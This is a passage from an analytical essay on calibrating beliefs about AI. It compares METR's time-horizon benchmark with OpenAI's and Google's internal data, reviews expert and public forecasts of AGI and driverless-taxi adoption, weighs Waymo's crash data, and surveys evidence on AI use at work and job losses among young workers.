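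Most of these differences would make the internal horizon shorter even if the agents were equally able. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes cuts the success rate by more than half. Some interventions must have corrected mistakes, but others may have supplied instructions that METR would have included from the start. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

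Both figures are in hours of human work, but they measure different things. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and a factor of 33 is only about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam's ratio is therefore strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can take over, but it doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

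Google's 41-fold ratio comes from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even as some components become automated. That fits Naam's argument. But the 41-fold ratio confirms the 33-fold one only to the extent that Google chose its tasks and judged success in a comparable way, and we can't tell that from the ratio alone.

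### Whether the gap is growing

If time horizons on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, the gap would matter less than it seems to, because with horizons doubling every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

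The published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The last row shows the same calculation assuming a fifth of the tasks were impossible for anyone.

| OpenAI's internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
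| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80% success on possible tasks | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.3 times |

The 80% figures come from extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks, so they are only approximate, though October's 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. The internal horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run rate and somewhat slower than its recent one, but the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. Whether real work is keeping up therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

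Naam responds to the objection, among others, that researchers may sometimes ask for something impossible, such as fixing a fault in a system the agent can't reach. Such requests lower the success rate at every task length, and they matter most for the 80% horizon, which leaves little room for failure. If they made up a fifth of all requests, they would explain much of the apparent stagnation. But correcting for them would lengthen October's 80% horizon less than threefold, so they can't explain most of the 33-fold gap.

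Measured success also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of these checks but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If four fifths were checks, it would be 68%, without any improvement in the agents. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the measured progress may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

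### How precise the ratio is

Errors in METR's human times can't explain the gap either. ErnestScribbler found that they could move every horizon by a factor of about 2.3, but that would still leave a 14-fold difference. That analysis also found a steady doubling time, but it didn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest human testers. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, making recent models' horizons too low and the true growth faster than METR reported.

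Fithian's reanalysis of 228 tasks casts further doubt on the ratio. He found that difficulty for AI barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and both internal horizons fall in that range. If OpenAI's tasks behave the same way, a slightly different success rate could put its 80% horizon almost anywhere from two to 30 minutes, and the ratio anywhere from about 200 to 13. The gap is large throughout that range, but the figure of 33 is much less exact than it looks. Fithian's curve also predicted results it had not been fitted to better than METR's did, judged by scoring rules of the same family as the Brier score.

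### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 20 update supports part of Naam's case. Kinniment and colleagues added tests of judgment, in which a computer can't simply check the answer, and Newsroom America describes two of them.

In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models are improving, though. METR rated the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness. Designing evaluations is METR's specialty, so its staff may be hard to please. It would help to know how many designs by human researchers they would call useful.

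In METR's other test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But even experts can disagree about the quality of a philosophical argument, so the models' low score could partly reflect different standards.

These results fit a wider pattern, in which companies can train models by trial and error much more easily when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the faster pace might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. People who doubt AI's judgment therefore have some direct evidence, but nobody has measured this weakness for long enough to forecast how soon it will disappear.

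### What defenders of the fast trend say

People who expect very fast progress put more weight on what is happening inside Anthropic. Two weeks before Naam's article, Mowshowitz (2026) published *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Mowshowitz argues that public models alone could suggest a steady pace with one jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models show progress at roughly twice the earlier rate. If Anthropic is far ahead, Naam's ratios for OpenAI and Google would not reflect this. But Anthropic's lead can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those compare each company's models with its own.

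Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected near-full automation of its research by the end of 2027. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic could therefore count a task that OpenAI's measure would exclude because someone had stepped in. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Extrapolating such a steep rise from near zero is especially risky because the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

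The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might not settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

A more modest defense of the benchmark is that nothing better exists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calling it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That may have been true when the group wrote it, but companies' records of real work are now a serious alternative, and would be a much better one if every company published them in the same form.

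### Dates for AGI

Experts are even further apart on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions.

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
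- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The widely quoted date of 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the probability of AGI to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the even chance to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine separate medians.

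Others expect dramatic change within a few years. *AI 2027*, as Naam summarizes it, predicts that in 2027 AI will do tasks that would take people years. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also gain when investors and customers believe that their products will soon be extraordinary.

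Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Under LEAP's definition, AI that falls short in even one occupation isn't AGI, so an automated AI researcher wouldn't be enough. Someone could consistently expect the researcher in 2028 and AGI in 2050, but they would have to explain why large numbers of automated researchers would need another 22 years to master law, teaching and accounting. Many who expect AGI early think that automated research would quickly remove the remaining weaknesses. Those who expect it late can point to METR's judgment tests and to the limits of computing power, data and real-world experience. LEAP's experts answered before the fall's mathematical results and internal data, so some may now expect AGI sooner.

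### What a calibrated person should aim for

Once a question has resolved, forecasts should be judged against the outcome, whatever the experts said. This will apply to LEAP's question about the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. METR's figure can settle that question even if Naam is right that the benchmark reveals little about work, but an accurate forecast would then show only that the forecaster understood the benchmark.

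For unresolved questions such as AGI, the median expert forecast is the obvious substitute for a known outcome, but it may need correcting. Experts know the subject, and a median reduces the influence of extreme views. However, experts have underestimated AI's test scores several times, so their next forecast of such scores will probably be too low as well. Nobody knows how large a correction should be or whether it should apply to AGI at all. In the 2022 tournament, an upward correction would have made the climate technology forecasts worse.

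Relying on the forecasters with the best records helps somewhat, but those records are short and cover related outcomes, so general optimism about technology can look like skill. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' near-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risks, so even real skill at predicting benchmarks may not extend to AGI.

Trends don't depend on anyone's reputation, and in the 2022 tournament a simple trend formula did better than individual participants. But choosing the trend is difficult, because two trends that both use 2026 data and measure tasks in human time give very different forecasts. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months from a work week in November 2026, it will reach about three months of work by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's internal 80% horizon keeps growing as it did in the first calculation above, it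 will be about half an hour by then.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a deeper problem: no measure of AI ability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. A test can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. The uneven difficulty that Fithian found is an example of this problem. The claim that AI is improving exponentially can therefore be true on one scale and false on another, even for the same models.

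Spreading probability widely is sensible when the evidence conflicts, but it isn't automatically neutral. Someone who treats every year from 2027 to 2100 as equally likely for AGI gives it only about a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which amounts to confidently rejecting the early dates. A very wide spread is also of little help to someone choosing a career or a government planning its budget, because it hardly separates the likely years from the unlikely ones.

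The best available approach is to combine these sources and state the weight given to each. LEAP's experts give AGI by 2039 about a 20% chance. If those who expect it early would say 90%, a person who gives the experts 70% of the weight and the early group 30% should answer 41%. With weights of 90% and 10%, the answer is 27%. Both answers are defensible, and no evidence available in 2026 can show that one is calibrated and the other isn't. An answer of 1% is much harder to justify, since it treats even the experts' cautious figure as 20 times too high. For questions like this one, a range of beliefs is reasonable, and only people well outside it can be called miscalibrated before the date arrives.

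### Claims that no outcome can settle

Some beliefs about AI can't be judged right or wrong because their wording doesn't specify what would make them true. For example, the claim that AI can do research tasks that take a person three hours doesn't specify how often it must succeed. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. An enthusiast could say this shows that AI can do such tasks, and a skeptic could say that it can't because it fails more than half the time. They might agree on every number, and waiting another year wouldn't show which had been right.

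The same ambiguity affects announcements by AI companies. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, Naam's comparison implied a horizon of 12 minutes for the company's agents. Both claims can be accurate, because OpenAI was describing work done under human direction and gave no success rate, while the 12-minute figure is for agents working without help and succeeding 80% of the time.

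Even careful surveys can be ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its AGI question defines AGI in the main text by comparison with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. AI could meet one of these standards years before the other.

A claim is checkable if it specifies the tasks, the success rate, the amount of help allowed, the date and who will judge. For example, a forecaster could give a probability that OpenAI's agents will complete at least 70% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October 2027. The question would still need a fixed mix of tasks, since researchers could otherwise change the rate by delegating different work.

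## Self-driving cars

We can use driverless taxis to test beliefs about AI in the physical world because companies and regulators count their trips and collisions. The leading US service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In mid-2025, the LEAP panel forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The public's forecasts fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

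### The 2025 forecasts

The question covered cars at Level 4 or above on a standard scale of automation. These cars drive themselves without human intervention, but may do so only in certain places or conditions. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that such cars provided 0.27% of trips in late 2024. The table shows each group's median forecast, followed by the range that the typical respondent thought had a 50% chance of containing the result.

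| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% (2.3% to 15%) | 20% (8% to 35%) |
| Public | 5% (2% to 8.6%) | 12% (5% to 20%) |
| Superforecasters | 2% (1% to 4.2%) | 8% (4% to 20%) |

Any result between 8% and 20% in 2030 would fall within all three ranges, so it wouldn't show that any group had been badly wrong. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a middle estimate of 25% or more, which is above the typical expert's, and a quarter of the experts said 10% or less.

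Optimists argued that the cars already worked on real streets, that Waymo was more than doubling its service every year, and that more driving would produce more data to improve the software. Some also expected Tesla to put large numbers of cheaper cars on the road. Doubters pointed to the industry's long history of missed promises, high costs, and the difficulty of driving in ice and snow. One doubter thought each new city needed so much preparation that growth would be closer to linear than exponential.

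### Growth since then

The 0.27% figure is really from spring 2025. Murphy and colleagues divided the roughly 36,000 trips a day that Waymo reported that April by an estimated 13.6 million US ride-hailing trips a day in 2024. Waymo was smaller in late 2024, so its true share then was lower.

By November 4, 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 trips a week, according to the investment research firm Sacra. That is about 71,000 trips a day, or 0.53% of the same 13.6 million. The true share is somewhat lower if Americans now take more ride-hailing trips than they did in 2024, and somewhat higher if other companies' driverless trips count.

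Waymo's trips therefore doubled in about a year and a half, a growth rate of about 1.6-fold a year. The next table shows how fast the share would have to grow to match each forecast at the end of 2030.

| | Forecast for 2030 | Yearly growth needed from late 2024 | Yearly growth needed from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 2.0-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Public | 12% | 1.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
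| Superforecasters | 8% | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |

Growth so far has been too slow to meet any of the three forecasts. If it stays at 1.6-fold a year, driverless cars will provide about 3.4% of trips at the end of 2030. If Waymo instead adds the same number of trips each year, the share will be about 1.2%. These groups have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but even the most cautious of them may have overestimated how quickly driverless cars will spread.

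Growth also seems to have slowed. Waymo's weekly trips rose from about 200,000 in early 2025 to 450,000 that December, but only to "more than 500,000" eleven months later, according to Sacra. In California, where most of the trips take place, riders took a record 1.53 million trips in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than a year earlier, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above April's. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July, which may partly explain the weak summer.

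Waymo's plans are a reason to expect faster growth. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000. At the current rate of about 18 trips per car per day, 20,000 cars would provide 2.6% of US ride-hailing trips. Its average share for 2027 would be lower because many of the cars would arrive during the year. So even if Waymo carries out its plan, the superforecasters' forecast of 2% for 2027 looks more accurate than the public's 5% or the experts' 7%, unless other companies grow very quickly.

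Waymo's plan to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would make the 2030 forecasts more plausible. If each car makes 18 trips a day, matching the superforecasters' 8% would take about 60,000 cars, the public's 12% about 91,000, and the experts' 20% about 151,000. To reach those sizes from 20,000 cars, the fleet would have to grow about 1.4-fold, 1.7-fold or twofold a year, respectively. But the plan is ambitious. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* mentions an interim goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, and in early November Waymo still had about 4,000.

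Adding cars doesn't increase trips proportionally, either. One LEAP forecaster put the fleet at 1,500 cars in 2025, which implies about 24 trips per car per day, a third more than now. Hubbard found that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but provided 3% fewer rides. The cars had no passenger for nearly 48% of those miles. Some of the empty driving may be preparation for new areas, which could lead to more rides later.

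Waymo also needs outside money to grow. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop its expansion soon. It is less clear whether investors would pay for a fleet of 150,000.

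### A national share made of a few cities

Robotaxis have a much larger share in some cities than the national figure of about 0.5%. The data firm YipitData estimates that they took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian technology news report.

Self-driving cars probably account for a smaller share of trips than of spending. A LEAP forecaster wrote in 2025 that Waymo rides cost 30% to 40% more than Uber and Lyft rides. If that is still true, 15% of spending is about 12% of trips. San Francisco and Los Angeles may therefore already have reached the share that the public expected nationally in 2030.

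This is decent evidence that many people will ride in driverless cars when they can, even at a higher price, so the 2030 result depends largely on how many more cities get the service and how quickly. A San Franciscan who judges by local streets will overestimate the national share, while someone in a city without the service could easily think driverless taxis are still an experiment.

### Whether the public was too skeptical

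The public expected less from driverless cars than the experts did and more than the superforecasters did, and neither group is an obviously better standard for judging the public's view. The experts know more about AI, but knowing how well the software drives isn't enough to predict how fast a company can buy cars, open depots and win over city governments. The superforecasters have better records of predicting world events, though they badly underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament.

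Two pieces of evidence favor the lower forecasts. Growth has been slow since 2025, and members of the public with worse forecasting records tended to expect faster progress, though this relationship was weak, as it was on the Millennium question.

The three groups' forecasts can be ranked once the 2030 result is known. LEAP scores a median forecast by its distance from the outcome in either direction. The public's forecast of 12% will be the closest if the true share is between 10% and 16%. The superforecasters' will be closest if the share is below 10%, and the experts' if it is above 16%. If the share is 3.4%, for example, the public will have done worse than the superforecasters because it was not skeptical enough.

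### What the crash data can show

Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter without a human driver, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). About two thirds of that is in California, where the company has to report its collisions to the state. Waymo's cars had 201 collisions there in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard's figures. That is down from about 10 in the previous quarter and is the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California has published such data.

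We can't directly compare that rate with human driving, because California counts any contact, however minor. Human drivers don't report every scraped bumper to a regulator, so their official rate would look too low next to Waymo's. A fair comparison has to use crashes that are recorded no matter who is driving, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag.

On those measures, Waymo appears to be safer. Many of the more optimistic LEAP forecasters cited its safety record, and one mentioned studies that found it had far fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers. An investor quoted in Waymo's (2026) funding announcement also said that its cars have significantly fewer serious-injury crashes, but investors have an interest in saying so. Such comparisons also have several weaknesses.

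- **Place.** Waymo chose where to start, and LEAP's doubters noted that its first cities had little or no ice and snow. The human figures need to come from the same streets, since crash rates vary greatly between cities.
- **Road type.** Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but the crashes tend to be more severe. Waymo's mix of roads changed when it left the freeways and again when it returned.
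- **Empty cars.** A car with nobody in it can't injure its passengers. Almost half of Waymo's California miles have no rider, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside. Injuries per mile would therefore be lower for Waymo even if its software drove exactly as well as a person. Airbag crashes, and injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, avoid most of this problem.
- **Remote help.** In the third quarter, Waymo's staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. The safety record belongs to the software and these people together.
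- **Authorship.** Waymo holds the most detailed data on its own crashes, so outsiders depend partly on what it decides to release.

Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence. The US has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 200 million miles, about a year of Waymo's driving, would involve 2.4 deaths on average. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would still have about a 9% chance of having no deaths that year. Injury crashes are much more common, so the evidence on them is stronger.

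A person who thinks Waymo's cars injure people more often than human drivers do on the same streets is probably wrong. Doubts about how the cars would manage a Minnesota winter are much more reasonable. So are doubts about other companies' cars, because Waymo's record is not evidence about different software.

### Refusing to ride for other reasons

LEAP's question was about market share, so a low answer doesn't show whether someone thinks the cars are dangerous. They could expect high prices, strict laws or bad weather to hold the service back. Asking people whether they would ride in a driverless car is a more direct measure of perceived safety, but the answers still mix beliefs with preferences. Some people may refuse because they think driverless cars crash more often, a belief that data can correct, while others may have reasons that have little to do with the crash rate.

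One reason for skepticism about self-driving cars is that many people would rather face a risk they can influence than a smaller one they can't. Sometimes this preference also makes sense for safety, because the average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk, tired and reckless ones. If a driverless car had 50% of the average driver's crash rate and a careful, sober driver had 40%, the careful driver would be slightly safer driving. This argument doesn't apply to someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber, though, because a stranger drives the Uber.

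Skepticism about self-driving cars may also reflect concern about blame. When a human driver kills someone, a court can hold that person responsible. Some people may prefer a system with clear responsibility to one with fewer crashes, and the crash statistics don't make that preference a mistake.

People can also dislike what driverless cars do to a city. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data from the analytics company Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo caused the decline. Someone who avoids Waymo to support those drivers, or who objects to thousands of empty cars adding to traffic, could fully accept that its cars are safer.

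The fear that one fault could affect every car at once is harder to assess. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars that share software could all make the same mistake after a bad update. A good crash record is only weak evidence against this fear, because years of ordinary driving can pass without an event that may happen once a decade.

Some LEAP forecasters expected people to become more accepting of driverless cars as they got used to them. Riders, like heavy chatbot users, may have thought well of the technology before they tried it, so a fair test of this prediction would offer free rides to a random group and survey everyone before and after.

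Even if riding makes people more trusting, it gives them almost no information about safety. At the California rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles and an average trip of 4.25 miles, a rider would expect about one collision of any kind in 39,000 trips. A car with ten times that rate would feel just as safe on a first ride. New riders who become convinced that the cars are safe may well be right, but a smooth trip isn't good evidence for that belief.

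To separate mistaken beliefs from preferences, a survey could ask people whether they think driverless cars or human drivers injure more people per mile, and how sure they are. It could then ask whether they would ride in a driverless car, and whether they would if it injured half as many people per mile as human drivers do. Accurate crash data might change the minds of people who would ride only under that condition. People who would refuse either way may already understand the risks.

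## AI at work and the effect on jobs

Few Americans think AI does any job better than the people paid to do it, but most expect it to reduce the number of jobs. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. The adults came from a panel recruited at random from residential addresses and were surveyed from August 12 to 18, 2024. The experts had been authors or presenters at one of 21 AI conferences and responded between August 14 and October 31, 2024. Their answers represent only those who replied.

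| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 5% | 19% |
| AI won't make much difference to the number of jobs | 14% | 33% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI today would drive people around better than professional drivers | 19% | 51% |

The share of the public who thought AI would beat professionals ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnoses. People can give AI these low ratings and still fear job losses and want the government to protect workers from it. The questions about ability concerned AI in 2024, while the question about jobs covered the next 20 years. A company may also replace workers with software that does the job worse if the software is cheap enough.

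The answers about productivity are harder to reconcile with those about jobs. If fewer people do the same amount of work, each must produce more. Yet at least 47% of adults expected fewer jobs without thinking it very likely that AI would make people more productive. Some of them chose "somewhat likely", and others may have taken the question to mean that people would become better at their work.

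The public was not consistently more pessimistic than the experts about specific occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% for journalists. The public was less likely than the experts to expect job losses among truck drivers (33% vs. 62%) and lawyers (23% vs. 38%), but more likely to expect them among teachers (43% vs. 31%). The public's low figure for truck drivers fits its doubts about how well AI drives.

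Much of the disagreement about total jobs may therefore be about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones. Presenting papers at AI conferences gives a person no special knowledge of that economic question, so the experts' 39% is a poor standard for judging whether the public's 64% is too high.

### How much AI people use

Experts think people in the US interact with AI much more often than people themselves report. McClain and colleagues found that 79% of experts thought people interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day. Only 27% of adults said they did, and 43% said they interacted with it less often than several times a week.

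Both the public and experts could be wrong. AI helps to choose what people see on social media and is used in banking and health care, often without any sign that it is there, so many people probably underestimate how often they encounter it. But experts may generalize from their own lives. In the same surveys, 98% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public.

People are more likely to notice generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In 2025, LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast in the study by Murphy and colleagues was 18% among experts and 10% among the public, compared with a baseline of 4.1% measured in November 2024.

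The most recent figure is 5.3% for August 2026, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a regular survey of adults aged 18 to 64. This is down from 6.3% in the second quarter, which the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey. The table shows what each figure would imply for late 2030 if growth since November 2024 continued.

| Latest reading used | Same percentage growth each year | Same number of points each year |
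|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 (6.3%) | 23% | 13% |
| August 2026 (5.3%) | 10% | 8% |

In the spring, the experts' forecast seemed on track and the public seemed too skeptical. After one more survey, the public's forecast looks almost exactly right. A single quarter's result can be off by chance, so it is too early to tell which group's forecast is more accurate.

Economists in another survey agreed with LEAP's public. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 10.1%, according to Karger and colleagues. They had started from a lower estimate for 2024, 3.35%, which may have lowered their forecasts.

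The measurement is rough. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that workers choose from ranges, such as one to four hours a day, and the survey uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals their answers allow. Someone who worked 40 hours over five days and chose that range every day could have used AI for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours, and the survey would count 12.5. The survey would also miss much of the work of an AI agent that runs for hours while its user does something else, so assisted hours may become a worse measure of AI's importance as agents improve.

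### Why adoption rates differ

Published AI adoption rates vary so widely that skeptics and enthusiasts can each cite one that supports their view. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work.

Firm surveys count a small bakery and a large bank equally, so firm and worker surveys can report different rates of AI use and both be right. Of 100 firms, for example, 82 might have five workers each and not use AI, while the other 18 have 100 workers each and do. If half the workers at the larger firms use it, then 18% of firms and 41% of workers use AI. Firm surveys may also miss workers who use chatbots without telling their employer.

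Worker surveys differ mainly in how much use they require.

| Measure, summer 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% |
| Employees who use AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 5.3% |

The first figure is from *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults. The second and last are from the Harvard tracker, and the other two are from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Dividing 5.3% by 40.5% suggests that the average user gets help from AI for about 13% of their working time, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. People who count as users may not use it often. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 30% of those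 who used AI at work had not done so in the past week.

Usage logs, the records that AI companies keep of conversations, don't depend on users' memory. But they count conversations instead of people, so someone who sends 50 requests a day has far more weight than someone who sends one a week. They also cover only one company's customers, and it can be hard to tell a user's occupation from a request, since either a nurse or a lawyer might ask to shorten an email. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that measures based on logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share.

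Worker surveys are the best of the three for judging what the public sees at work. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. According to Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who say AI saves them at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all hours saved.

A worker who says AI has changed little in their office may therefore be right about the office, but that doesn't mean AI can't do the work. When two people have nearly the same tasks and only one uses AI, something other than AI's abilities must explain the difference.

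### Five groups forecast the economy

The public's expectations look much less gloomy in a survey that asked for numerical forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The next table shows their median forecasts of annual US economic growth and of the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. "Rapid" means that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. "AI experts" combines the AI company staff and the policy researchers.

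| | Growth, 2025–2029 | Same, if rapid | Growth, 2045–2049, if rapid | Participation, 2050 | Same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All the groups expected growth of about 2.5% a year through 2029, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. In the rapid scenario, the public expected more growth by the late 2040s and a smaller fall in participation than economists did.

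The agreement on 2.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents saw historical data before they answered, which probably kept many of them close to the current rate. The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario, the result was a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 8.4%.

Labor force participation would fall even without AI because the population is aging. Economists expected a rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference to AI and estimate that it equals around 10 million lost jobs.

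The public's milder forecasts seem to conflict with the 64% who in 2024 expected fewer jobs, and with the 70% in Quinnipiac's poll this March. One explanation is that the forecasting survey, which took eight hours on average and paid members of the public $30 to $40, attracted unusually patient people. Another is that "fewer jobs" can mean a small loss. Someone who expects AI to remove 1% of jobs and someone who expects it to remove half would both choose that answer, and they would look equally worried in the headline figure.

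### Young workers

The most detailed evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks.

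There was no widespread loss of jobs at the firms studied. Their total employment rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed of five groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

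Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and were absent where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Both patterns are consistent with AI causing the losses. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms or accounted for rising interest rates.

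Several other results make it hard to say how much of the gap AI caused.

- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground. Of the 30 points they have lost relative to the least exposed occupations since mid-2020, about 13 only undid that boom.
- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9. Some other problem in the graduate job market could explain the difference, but so could AI, if it is best at what people learn in college.
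- **The sample.** ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical firms. For 2022 to 2024, the payroll data showed a gap of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed groups, but a national Census survey showed only 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

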